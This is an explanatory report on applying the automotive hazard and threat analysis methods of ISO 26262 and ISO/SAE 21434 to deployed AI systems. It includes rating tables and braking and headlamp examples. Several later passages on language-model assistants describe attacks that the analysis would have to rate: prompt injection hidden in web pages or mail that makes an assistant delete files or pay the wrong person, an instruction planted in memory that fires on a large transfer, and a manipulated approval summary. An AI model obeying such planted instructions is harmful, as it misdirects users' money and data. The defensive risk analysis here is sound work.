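# Adapting automotive safety and security risk analysis to deployed AI systems

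## The two automotive standards and their risk analyses

Carmakers and their suppliers use risk analysis to establish how a vehicle's electronics could harm people and how much protection each function needs as a result. Two international standards set out the procedures. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions in electronics and software, and its risk analysis is called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity, covers attacks on vehicle electronics and software, and its risk analysis is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Researchers and standards committees now ask how far these procedures can be applied to deployed AI systems. A deployed AI system is a learned model in use, together with the software, data sources, memory and tools around it. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than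 from rules written by engineers. Examples of deployed AI systems include a camera system that recognises pedestrians and a language-model assistant that reads its user's mail and sends replies.

A car needs both analyses because the same accident can have causes that behave differently. Suppose the brakes come on at full force on a motorway with nothing ahead. The cause could be a failed sensor, a programming error, or a message that somebody forged on the vehicle's internal network. Hardware faults occur at random, and engineers can estimate their rates. An attacker picks the moment, looks for the easiest way in, and may be able to repeat the attack on every vehicle of the same type. An attack can also suddenly become much easier once somebody publishes it. Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that the first attacker on a family of components needs weeks or months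 of preparation, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. A failure rate cannot express this, so the security analysis rates the attacker's effort instead.

Deployed AI systems can cause harm through their own errors or because someone attacks them. A perception network can miss a pedestrian in ordinary rain, and an attacker can alter a road sign so that the network misreads it. A language-model assistant can delete the wrong file by mistake, or because a web page it was reading contained hidden instructions. The automotive procedures give engineers a systematic way to get from a description of the system to a list of possible harms, a rating for each harm, and requirements that somebody has to meet. These procedures may not transfer well to AI systems, because they were devised for components whose intended behaviour engineers could write down in advance,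 and nobody writes down a learned model's behaviour in that way.

### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

The HARA belongs to the concept phase of development, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers. Functional safety deals with systematic failures, such as a mistake in a specification or in code, and random hardware failures. Schildbach's *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the procedure and stresses that some of its terms are narrow. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, so damage to the car alone does not count. A malfunction is a departure from the design intent, so the term excludes a function that works as designed but still hurts someone. The aim is the absence of "unreasonable" risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the given context, rather than the absence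 of all risk.

The work begins with the item, meaning the system or combination of systems under analysis, and its function at vehicle level. Engineers describe what the item does, within which limits, and how it interacts with its surroundings, but leave open how hardware and software will achieve this. An item must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. In an emergency braking function, for example, a camera and a radar monitor the road, and a controller triggers the brakes. The HARA then considers the item without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains. Engineers do not yet count a second sensor or a monitoring circuit as reducing risk, because the analysis has yet to establish whether the item needs one.

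Next, the engineers list the ways in which the item could malfunction. They may brainstorm, work through a failure mode and effects analysis (a systematic list of how each part can fail and what follows), or consult quality records and field studies. For emergency braking the list would include no braking, braking too late, braking too weakly, and braking without cause. A malfunction by itself has no rating. The engineers combine it with an operating situation, and where the two together could hurt someone they have a hazardous event. They rate each hazardous event on three scales:

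- Severity (S) is the harm the event could cause. It runs from S0, no injuries, through S1, light or moderate injuries, and S2, severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure (E) is how often the operating situation arises, from E0, almost never, to E4, very frequently. The German automotive industry association, the VDA, publishes a catalogue of driving situations with suggested classes.
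- Controllability (C) is the ability of an average driver, in a fit state and with ordinary training, to avoid the harm. It runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, defines it as one of four levels that specify which requirements and safety measures an item needs to avoid unreasonable residual risk, with A the least stringent and D the most. Combinations below A are labeled QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary good engineering practice is enough. The standard uses a lookup table, but Schildbach shows that adding the three class numbers gives the same results. A sum of 10, which only S3, E4 and C3 can reach, yields ASIL D, while 9 yields C, 8 yields B and 7 yields A. A sum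 of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, yields QM.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

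Half of the 36 combinations end in QM. Eight lead to A, six to B, three to C and a single one to D.

Suppose the emergency braking function brakes at full force without cause, at motorway speed and with another car close behind. A collision at that speed can kill, which gives S3. Driving in motorway traffic is an everyday situation, which gives E4, and the driver can do almost nothing before the impact, which gives C3. Together, these ratings give ASIL D. If the same malfunction occurs in a slow queue, with the same exposure and controllability but only light injuries, the severity falls to S1 and the level to ASIL B. These ratings are illustrative, though the ASIL D rating is in line with published practice. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking as examples of ASIL D, along with inadvertent airbag deployment. It assigns B to an outage of a front or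 rear camera and A to the loss of the rear lights on both sides. A brake that fails to act can also reach ASIL D. Schrade, in a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, concludes from a HARA that such a system must guarantee low decelerations with ASIL D.

Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement. In this example, the goal could be "The emergency braking function shall not apply full braking force without a valid reason." This goal has ASIL D. Engineers then break it down into requirements for parts of the system, and each requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. For hardware, the ASIL also determines the permissible rate of random failures. Schildbach, drawing on the 2011 edition, gives this rate as 10 failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C.

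None of the three scales measures how often the malfunction will occur. Exposure concerns the situation on the road, and developers have to reduce the failure rate afterwards. *Risk Management Core* (2023), an analysis of how different standards represent risk, accordingly finds that ISO 26262 merges risk reduction and integrity into the determination of the ASIL. An analyst can therefore carry out a HARA on a braking function that contains a learned model, and arrive at ASIL D, without knowing the model's error rate. The difficulty arises later, when someone has to show that the model meets the requirement.

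The ratings are harder to assign than to combine. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects, all about unintended drive force or torque in varying traffic situations. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Wu and colleagues then gave nine language models the 1,000 test cases. The models identified the people at risk well but graded the risk poorly, and they were particularly weak on controllability. GPT-5.5 did best on the ASIL, with a macro-F1 of 0.261 out of a possible 1, a measure that counts rare levels as much as common ones. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models dismissed as QM 41.0 percent of the cases with a true ASIL of A, B or C, up from 14.9 percent.

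So the expertise lies in rating S, E and C, and much of it is specific to driving. A catalogue of road situations doesn't help rate the exposure of an assistant that handles mail. Even in cars, controllability changes once the driver stops driving. Schildbach notes that at automation level 3 or higher, where the system drives, the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 because the person on board may be unable to take over. Only the right-hand column of the ASIL table then applies, and there every S3 event receives an ASIL, even in the rarest situations the table covers. An AI agent that acts faster than anyone can check it, or with nobody watching, would be in much the same position.

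### Threat analysis and risk assessment

For security, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines the TARA as a collection of modular methods that engineers can use in the concept phase and later in the vehicle's life. An item means nearly the same as in ISO 26262, and the standard's example of a vehicle-level function is braking. Before the analysis starts, engineers define the item's boundary, functions and preliminary architecture, and state their assumptions, for example that certain messages are encrypted in transit. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, note that the standard specifies what analysts must do but not how. Two companies can therefore both comply while using different scales.

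The analysts first identify assets. An asset is anything that has value or contributes to value, such as a control unit, a sensor, a piece of software or the data that pass between them. Its properties that need protection are mainly confidentiality (nobody unauthorised can read it), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (it is there when needed). For each asset and property, the analysts ask how losing the property could harm a road user. They record the harm as a damage scenario, which does not describe how the property was lost. Abouelnaga and Jakobs use braking as their example. The asset is the communication with the brakes, the property is integrity, and the damage scenario is the same crash as in the HARA, a high-speed collision with another vehicle after unintended full braking.

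The threat scenario describes how the compromise comes about. In the braking case, an attacker forges messages to the brake control unit on the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units, and the messages lose their integrity. Many analysts use a checklist such as STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Such a checklist helps them identify kinds of threat but does not describe how an attacker would proceed.

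The analysts then rate the impact of each damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety rating comes from the severity classes of ISO 26262. S3 corresponds to severe, so unintended full braking at motorway speed has a severe safety impact. The other three categories have no counterpart in the HARA. For AI systems outside vehicles, this may be the most important difference between the two procedures. When a language-model assistant discloses private letters or pays a fraudulent invoice, nobody is injured, so analysts conducting a HARA would assign S0 and assess the loss no further. In a TARA, they could record it as a privacy or financial impact. However, a TARA counts only losses to road users, including passengers, pedestrians and vehicle owners. Breier and Hou note that a company may add categories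 for damage to its own assets.

Analysts next identify attack paths, the sequences of deliberate actions by which an attacker realises a threat scenario. They can work downwards from the threat scenario, often with an attack tree that splits a goal into the steps that would achieve it, or upwards from known vulnerabilities. For the forged brake messages, they might find two paths. In the first, an attacker breaks into the navigation unit over its cellular connection and makes it send false brake requests, which the gateway between the vehicle's networks forwards to the brake controller. In the second, the attacker gets into the car and plugs a device into the diagnostic port.

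Analysts then give each path an attack feasibility rating, from very low to high, based on how easily an attacker could carry it out. Where several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest rating, on the reasoning that an attacker will take the easiest route. If the cellular path is rated medium and the diagnostic port very low, the threat scenario's rating is medium.

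Impact and feasibility together determine the risk value, an integer from 1, the lowest risk, to 5, the highest. A company may use a formula or a matrix of its own. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce the example matrix from the standard:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
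| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged brake messages have a severe impact and medium feasibility, so their risk value is 4. If attackers could get in only through the diagnostic port, the value would be 2, the lowest the matrix assigns to a severe impact.

The standard's own worked example is a headlamp. An attacker compromises the navigation unit over Bluetooth, sends malicious signals through the gateway and switches the lamp off while the car is travelling at night, and the car hits a tree. The impact is severe and the feasibility medium, so the risk value is again 4. A second attack floods the network so that information about oncoming cars does not arrive and the lamp stays on low beam. The operational impact is moderate and the feasibility low, so the risk value is 2. Marques and colleagues repeated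 the exercise with ratings from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and a five-row matrix of their own, and obtained 3 for the first attack and 2 for the second. They suggest that the lower value for the first attack may be more realistic, since it reflects the particular Bluetooth attack. The difference also shows that a risk value means little without the scales used to produce it.

Finally, the company decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another party, or retain it. It could avoid the risk by removing the connection between the navigation unit and the braking network, for example, or reduce it with a protective measure. If it decides to reduce the risk, it sets a cybersecurity goal, the counterpart of a safety goal, such as protecting the integrity of brake requests. If it shares the risk, or retains it based on assumptions, it records the reasons as a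 cybersecurity claim and may have to monitor whether they still hold. Reducing a risk also relies on assumptions. Carmakers often protect bus messages with cryptographic authentication, and Breier and Hou observe that such schemes assume that control units keep their keys secret and that nobody can bypass the units' start-up and update checks. A measure against one attack path therefore gives the analysts new assets to examine.

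### Harm without a fault or an attacker

The emergency braking function can also stop the car on the motorway because the system mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle, even though the camera works, the software runs as written, and nobody has tampered with anything. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases. It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on proper awareness of the situation and that awareness comes from sensors and processing algorithms, above all in emergency intervention systems and in driving automation from level 1 to level 5. It adds a class of causes more than a way of rating them, and according to *Risk Management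 Core*, it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for risk evaluation. Many errors of a learned perception model are functional insufficiencies, since the hardware and the code can both be in order when the model gets a scene wrong.

The 2024 document on artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems on board vehicles and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a safety life cycle for such systems, guidance on training data, and measures for the period of operation. It also covers functions outside ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO acknowledges that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on processes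 or products. The specification therefore concentrates on the assurance argument, a structured case that links claims to evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe. It does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which remain at vehicle level. Engineers perform a HARA on the whole function, and the AI component's safety requirements come from that analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 has no scale for rating the risks of an AI system outside a car, so anyone who needs one has to go back to the HARA and the TARA.

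### The standards in late 2026

ISO 26262 is in its second edition, published in 2018. A third is in preparation, and the parts whose progress is public are working drafts. DPS's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4*, a project page of the Albanian standards body, gives 3 March 2026 as the end of the comment period on a second working draft of that part, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* shows that part at the same stage. Part 3, which contains the HARA, is to be retitled "Product development at the item level", according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, the entry of the German standards institute. The scope is unchanged in the published summaries. The drafts address hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and leave out nominal performance, so the division of labour with ISO 21448 looks likely to continue. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a consultancy's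 blog post, predicted that the new edition would tailor Part 6, on software, to machine learning and would not appear before 2027. The prediction about content is nearly three years old and comes from outside the committee. A working draft still has to pass through committee, enquiry and approval stages, so publication in 2027 looks early.

A second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is further off. Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint working group, presented the plans in December 2025 in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*. Development was to start in 2026 and take three years or more, which suggests publication in 2029 at the earliest. The group had decided to keep the scope and structure. It planned to add guidance on carrying out a TARA in different circumstances, such as from a supplier's point of view or with partial information. It also planned to include at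 least two worked examples, so that readers would not treat a single one as a blueprint, and to merge in a separate report on verification and validation. The planned changes do not include AI, and nothing in the slides suggests a TARA for learned models, but the slides list only major themes, so smaller additions remain possible.

One of the group's decisions still affects AI. The new edition will continue to exclude systems outside the vehicle, although it will refer to applicable standards and clarify how such systems relate to the item. The present edition already allows engineers to consider back-end servers while keeping them out of scope. For a voice assistant whose language model runs in a data centre, the standard therefore covers the microphone, the software in the car and the connection, but not the model. Standards work on AI itself is going into separate documents. The most recent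 is a technical report on methods and metrics for evaluating the safety of AI in road vehicles, begun in June 2026 according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/SAE 21434 is law. Schildbach describes the legal weight of ISO 26262 as indirect. In some countries a manufacturer can defend itself against a liability claim by showing that the state of technology gave it no way to avoid or recognise the defect, and experts regard ISO 26262 as a more or less complete record of that state. The obligation is firmer for security, because UN Regulation 155 makes a cybersecurity management system and a vehicle-level risk assessment conditions of type approval, the official clearance that a new vehicle type needs before it can be sold in countries that apply the regulation. The manufacturer can choose its method of analysis, but it must consider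 the threats listed in Annex 5, which include debugging ports left over from development and the extraction of cryptographic keys.

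## Running the safety and security analyses together

A HARA and a TARA of the same braking function can both identify the same crash. If two teams carry them out without talking to each other, they may rate the crash differently, miss a cause that falls partly within each team's field, or specify protective measures that interfere with each other. Co-engineering means coordinating safety and security work throughout a system's life cycle, so that each group of engineers takes account of the other's findings, requirements and measures. Co-analysis is the part of co-engineering that concerns risk analysis. *Co-engineering of Safety and Security Life Cycles for Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Bramberger, Martin and colleagues, 2019) found that no standard offered a structured process for co-engineering, and that ISO 26262 had only informative guidance on how safety and cybersecurity might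 interact. *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025) reports that most methods still handle functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity independently.

### From exchanged results to a joint analysis

Companies can couple the two analyses more or less tightly. In the loosest arrangement, separate teams carry out the HARA and the TARA with their own methods and exchange certain findings, such as severity ratings, at agreed points. A tighter arrangement is to run the analyses in sequence, using the output of one as the starting material for the other. In a single joint analysis, one team works from one model of the system and one list of losses, and considers faults and attacks together as causes.

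*SaSeVAL* (2021), a method for planning security tests, does the two analyses in sequence, for example. The engineers first do a HARA and derive safety goals. They then describe how an attacker could use a given threat to violate a goal, and turn the description into a test. If an attack remains uncovered, the test engineer should add a description or justify the omission. This order keeps the security work focused on injuries, but a threat to money or privacy alone is likely to be left out because no safety goal covers it.

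Bramberger and colleagues want the HARA and the TARA to run in parallel but interwoven, since each can reveal hazards the other would miss. They also link safety and security after the risk analysis, using the ASIL and a security risk level together to determine which activities from the safety and security guidelines a project must perform. A software tool checks that the resulting process still complies with both. They tried this on a fleet of autonomous model cars that drive in a platoon and exchange messages.

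### Where the two analyses meet

The item definition is the easiest thing to share. Both standards start with one, and their requirements are similar enough that a single description can serve both, although ISO 26262 requires more detail about the item's surroundings. A shared description prevents the teams from unknowingly analysing different systems, for example if only one team included the navigation unit.

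Severity is the second point where the two analyses meet. The TARA takes its safety rating from the HARA classes, so S3, S2, S1 and S0 become severe, major, moderate and negligible. Teams can still rate the same harm differently. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020), which is based on the draft standard, rates the safety impact of headlamps going out at night as major, while the example in the published standard rates it as severe. Both arrive at a risk value of 4 because the paper also assumes an easier attack. Equal risk values can therefore hide a disagreement about how badly people would be hurt. Bühl's *Asset Identification and Impact Rating* recommends that the two teams agree on the scale before anyone rates the first collision. Bühl works for a company that sells TARA software, but the teams can do this in a meeting, without the software.

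The teams can also match a damage scenario with a hazardous event if the vehicle does the same thing in the same situation in both, whatever the cause. This works only if the damage scenario specifies the situation. In their damage scenarios, Dantas and colleagues assume night driving for the headlamps that go out and morning driving for headlamps that cannot be switched on. They rate the second scenario as moderate.

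Many entries in one analysis will have no counterpart in the other. An attacker who alters the lighting control unit's firmware can cause a crash, but Bühl points out that one who only copies it takes the manufacturer's know-how without endangering anyone. Conversely, a sensor can fail from wear without any attack. The entries worth discussing are attacks that could injure someone but have no counterpart in the HARA. For example, an attacker might apply the brakes and lock the steering at the same time, which random faults would hardly ever do. The safety team may then have to add a hazardous event.

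Analysts can reuse severity ratings from the HARA unchanged in the TARA, but not the ASIL, because it also includes exposure and controllability, which both depend on the cause being accidental.

### Published methods and what they found

SAHARA (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment) was an early attempt to couple the two analyses. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, dates it to 2015, six years before ISO/SAE 21434 appeared. SAHARA extends the HARA with the STRIDE checklist of threats, so that engineers look for attacks that could undermine the safety concept. It also rates the resources and know-how an attacker would need. Rosenstatter and Olovsson, in *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements*, object that SAHARA assigns a security level but gives no way to turn it into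 system requirements.

*From HARA and TARA to Risk-Based Safety and Security Dependency Testing* (Trentinaglia, Fockel and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the two analyses separate and then searching for ways faults and attacks combine. The white paper, from the research institute Fraunhofer IEM and the test-equipment maker dSPACE, uses the example of an emergency braking system with a radar, a camera, a controller that compares the two sensors, a driver display and a unit that applies the brakes. Engineers model these components and the messages between them. They then attach the TARA threat "manipulated camera data" to the camera and the HARA hazard "no emergency braking" to the braking unit.

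Software then calculates how missing, unexpected or wrong messages would spread through the system and lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults and attacks that suffice to cause the hazard. In the example, the software predicts that tampered camera data prevents braking only if the radar also gives wrong values. Because this prediction comes from a model, the software also generates tests to check whether a smaller combination is enough. These tests are worth running because the message model requires a braking decision when the comparison of the two sensors succeeds, so an attacker who makes the camera disagree with the radar might prevent braking without any radar fault. Trentinaglia and colleagues built a working demonstrator, in which an engineer still runs the final tests by hand, but they give no figures for the dependencies it uncovered.

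Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, propose a joint analysis. It builds on system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control and so includes harmful interactions between components that all work as designed. The analysis has five steps:

1. The team lists the losses to avoid, such as injury, damage to the vehicle and leaked data, and the conditions that could lead to them.
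2. It draws the control structure, including the driver, and maps it onto the physical components and their connections to the outside world.
3. For each command, it asks whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
4. For each unsafe command, it builds a loss scenario tree. The branches lead down to the components involved, then to the kind of cause (one of the six STRIDE threats or an accidental failure), and finally to the steps by which the cause takes effect.
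5. It rates the risk.

Li and colleagues applied this method to emergency braking on an experimental vehicle. One unsafe command was to brake when the obstacle was beyond the safe distance. The tree included forged commands to the brake module, flooding of the network, false echoes sent to the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and light strong enough to blind it. It also included accidental failures of the same components. Showing attacks and failures together is the best feature of the method, because engineers can see which components to protect so that one measure blocks several causes.

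The rating step is less convincing. Li and colleagues rate accidental failures with the ordinary HARA. They rate attacks by controllability (0 to 3), severity (0 to 3) and feasibility (1 to 5), then look up a level in what they call a unified risk matrix. The matrix amounts to adding the three numbers and subtracting 2, so feasibility replaces the exposure rating used to determine the ASIL. The unwanted braking command was rated 3 for controllability, 2 for severity and 3 for feasibility, which gives level 6. In *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, that level corresponds to ASIL C and to a security risk level of 4 out of 5.

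An ASIL that depends on feasibility is unstable. If somebody publishes the attack and its feasibility rises from 3 to 4, the level rises to 7 and the ASIL from C to D, even though the crash, the road and the driver haven't changed. The brake module's developers would then have designed it to the wrong ASIL without making a mistake. The matrix can also assign an ASIL where nobody is in danger. Severity is the highest of the safety, financial, operational and privacy ratings, so a serious privacy loss, which ISO 26262 would not cover, reaches ASIL D if the victim can't prevent it and feasibility is medium.

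Li and colleagues conclude from a single case study of their own that their method identifies more causes than its alternatives. They rate its complexity as high, compared with low for a failure mode and effects analysis or an attack tree. They also assume that searching for unsafe commands will usually reveal the security problems too. That is plausible for malware that reaches the brakes, but a thief can copy location data without issuing an unsafe braking command. A team that adopts the joint search for causes would benefit from keeping a separate list of privacy losses and from keeping the ASIL and the risk value as separate results.

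### Exposure when the attacker can wait

The role of chance is a deeper reason the ASIL and the risk value are hard to merge. Under ISO 26262, exposure concerns driving situations that become dangerous "if coincident with the failure mode under analysis", as quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). A random fault coincides with such a situation only by chance, so if cars are almost never in that situation, the fault will almost never occur in it.

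Suppose that sudden braking is deadly (S3) and uncontrollable (C3) only on a narrow mountain road with a lorry close behind, a situation with the lowest exposure class in the ASIL table (E1). The classes add up to 7, which gives ASIL A. An attacker who has planted code in the car can have it monitor speed and position until the car is on such a road. The situation is then effectively always available to the attacker, so E4 describes it better than E1. The sum becomes 10, which gives ASIL D. The crash is the same, so the three-level difference comes entirely from the assumption about timing.

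In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher found the same problem when they analysed a research vehicle for automated driving. An attacker who falsified the data that set the vehicle's target speed could trigger the emergency brake at an opportune moment, such as when the vehicle was in the centre of a junction, where stopping would be hazardous. They assumed the attacker was an expert, because anyone can buy a car once it is on sale and practise on it.

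E4 is still an upper bound, because the attacker may lose access before the situation arises, perhaps at the next software update, and some cars never drive in the mountains. But an attacker with access to ten thousand cars of one model needs only one of them to be in the right place. Waiting also weakens the protection that a large minimal cut set seems to offer. A design that fails only if camera tampering and a radar fault coincide is unlikely to fail by chance, but an attacker can prepare the tampering and wait for the radar to fail.

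A security engineer could reply that attack feasibility already accounts for the attacker's choice of when to attack. ISO/SAE 21434 has no exposure rating, but one common way to rate feasibility, which Breier and Hou describe, includes a factor called window of opportunity. An attacker who depends on a rare situation has a narrow window, which should lower the feasibility and therefore the risk value.

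How well this works depends on how analysts define the window. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021), which presents an automotive risk assessment model, splits the factor in two because practitioners found it unclear. One part is the kind of access the attack needs, from dismantling a component to connecting from anywhere. The other is how long the asset is exposed, from a single rare moment that the attacker can't trigger, such as the programming of a component in the factory, to unlimited exposure. Both parts concern the attacker's access to the asset, not the driving situation. Code planted over the cellular network through an always-open connection therefore gets the widest window, whether the deadly situation occurs daily or once a year.

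That rating is correct for planted code, because waiting takes the attacker almost no effort. It is too high for someone who must dazzle the lidar from the roadside as the car enters a particular bend. Sensors are always active, so their exposure counts as unlimited, and the rating does not reflect how rare the bend is. Some feasibility methods leave out the window of opportunity. Breier and Hou mention one based only on whether the attack comes over a network, from nearby, through local access or through physical contact.

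An analyst can stretch the definition to count the wait. For the forged brake commands, Li and colleagues' five factors add up to 15, including 1 point for an easy window. A difficult window would score 10, raising the total to 24 and lowering the feasibility from medium to low. The risk value of a severe impact would then fall from 4 to 3 in the standard's example matrix. This reduction is fair for the person at the roadside but unjustified for the planted code.

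The reply therefore works as a defence of the TARA, which doesn't need an exposure rating as long as the damage scenario specifies the dangerous situation and the attack path includes waiting for it. It does not justify using the ASIL to decide how much protection a function needs against attack. A company that did so would give the function only the least protection that any ASIL calls for against the mountain-road attack, because accidents there are rare.

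### Controllability when nobody can react

In ISO 26262, controllability depends on the "timely reactions of the persons involved". Those people have to notice that something is wrong, understand it and still have a working way to intervene. Li and colleagues describe a driver who doesn't brake for an obstacle because a faulty display shows the assistance system as working when it has failed. An attacker who controls the display could show the same false status on purpose, and time the attack so that the driver has no chance to react in time.

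The HARA rating may therefore be too favourable for an attack. If drivers can easily override a malfunction, a hazardous event with S3 and E4 has a controllability of C1 and receives ASIL B. If the attacker also disables the override, controllability becomes C3 and the event receives ASIL D. Several security methods do rate controllability, including the one from EVITA, a research project on in-vehicle networks that began publishing its method in 2009, and the joint method of Li and colleagues. Analysts who use controllability should rate it again for each attack path, because the HARA rating is based on the assumption that nobody is working against the driver.

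Opinions differ on how much a person can help once the car drives itself. Benyahya and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies*, expect human intervention to control an attack on a vehicle at automation level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, while vehicles at levels 4 and 5 must cope alone. Schildbach, as reported earlier, expects C3 from level 3 upwards. This stricter view seems safer for attacks, because a person needs a request to take over and some seconds to respond, and an attacker has good reason to prevent both. In a driverless car every event is rated C3, so the rating no longer distinguishes between events.

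### When a security measure delays the brakes

Safety and security measures can conflict even if both analyses are correct. In Li and colleagues' emergency braking system, the safety requirements include short delays in transmitting and processing data, and the security requirements include encrypted and authenticated messages, checks on each control unit and intrusion detection. Encryption and authentication take computing time and make messages longer. Li and colleagues mark six conflicts between four security requirements and three requirements on delay. They don't measure the delays, but at 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about one metre further before braking for every 30 milliseconds of delay.

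The teams can settle part of this by revisiting which security properties each asset needs. In the standard's headlamp example, as Bühl notes, the request to the lamp needs integrity but not confidentiality. The same is true of a brake request, so the engineers can authenticate it without encrypting it, provided the check fits into the time the safety team allows between detection and braking.

It is harder to decide what the brake controller should do with a request that fails the check. If the controller ignores the request, an attacker who corrupts messages can switch emergency braking off, but if it brakes anyway, the check has no effect. The right choice depends on whether missing or unwanted braking is worse in the situation, and on whether a driver is there to take over. The safety team knows which failure is worse and the security team knows which one an attacker could cause more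 easily, so they need to decide together.

Safety measures can also help attackers. Rosenstatter and Olovsson give the example of two redundant modules, each of which treats the other as active while an attacker sends the messages.

### Coupled analysis for an AI assistant

All these methods come from work on vehicles, as does the joint workflow for perception networks that Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) proposed. Much of the search for causes would still work for a language-model assistant that reads mail and makes payments. The team can write one description of the assistant and its tools, and one list of harmful outcomes. "The assistant pays the wrong person" covers both a misread invoice and an indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads for the user. The STPA questions also transfer because they concern whether an action such as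 a payment is missing, unwanted, late or out of order, not the reasoning behind it.

The ratings need more work. The safety and security analysts need a common scale for financial and privacy losses, or they will rate the same payment differently depending on its cause. A low exposure rating would also understate the risk of an attack, as in the mountain road example. If a user transfers a large sum only once in several years, the assistant will rarely have a chance to get it wrong by accident, but an attacker could plant an instruction in the assistant's memory that takes effect only when the user makes such a transfer.

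An unattended agent, like a driverless car, rates C3. If a person must approve each payment, controllability improves only if that person sees the true recipient and amount. When the model writes the summary on the approval screen, an attacker who has influenced the model may have influenced the summary too, like the forged display in the car. Taking the recipient and amount directly from the payment system is safer.

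Protective measures can conflict in an assistant as well. A developer might have the assistant stop work whenever it detects a suspicious instruction. That limits the damage from a successful injection, but it also lets anyone who can email the user halt the assistant. This hardly matters if the assistant sorts newsletters, but if it forwards alarms from a hospital ward, the stop belongs on the list of harmful outcomes.

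## What "fixed and fully specified" means, and where learned models depart from it

The HARA and the TARA suit components that are "fixed and fully specified", such as brake controllers. That description combines five premises:

1. Engineers can write down the required behaviour for the inputs that matter.
2. They can trace each requirement to a part that implements it.
3. Behaviour stays the same between releases.
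4. Interfaces limit what one part can do to another.
5. Engineers can locate a weakness and repair it without disturbing the rest.

A learned model may satisfy some of these premises and not others, and which ones it satisfies can differ widely between, for example, a pedestrian detector and a language-model assistant. The detector is a neural network, a program that computes its output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. It receives camera images and returns a box around each person it finds. The assistant reads its user's mail, writes replies and makes payments through software tools, so most of its input and output is open text.

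### Writing down the required behaviour

ISO 26262 requires each safety requirement to be unambiguous, comprehensible, feasible, verifiable, free of contradictions and atomic, meaning that engineers cannot split it further at that level. The whole set must also be complete (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, 2011). In the V-model, the standard's development process, engineers refine requirements step by step down the left side of the V and test the result against them up the right side. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, find that this process makes a stronger assumption, that the requirements at each level are complete enough to check the next level against them.

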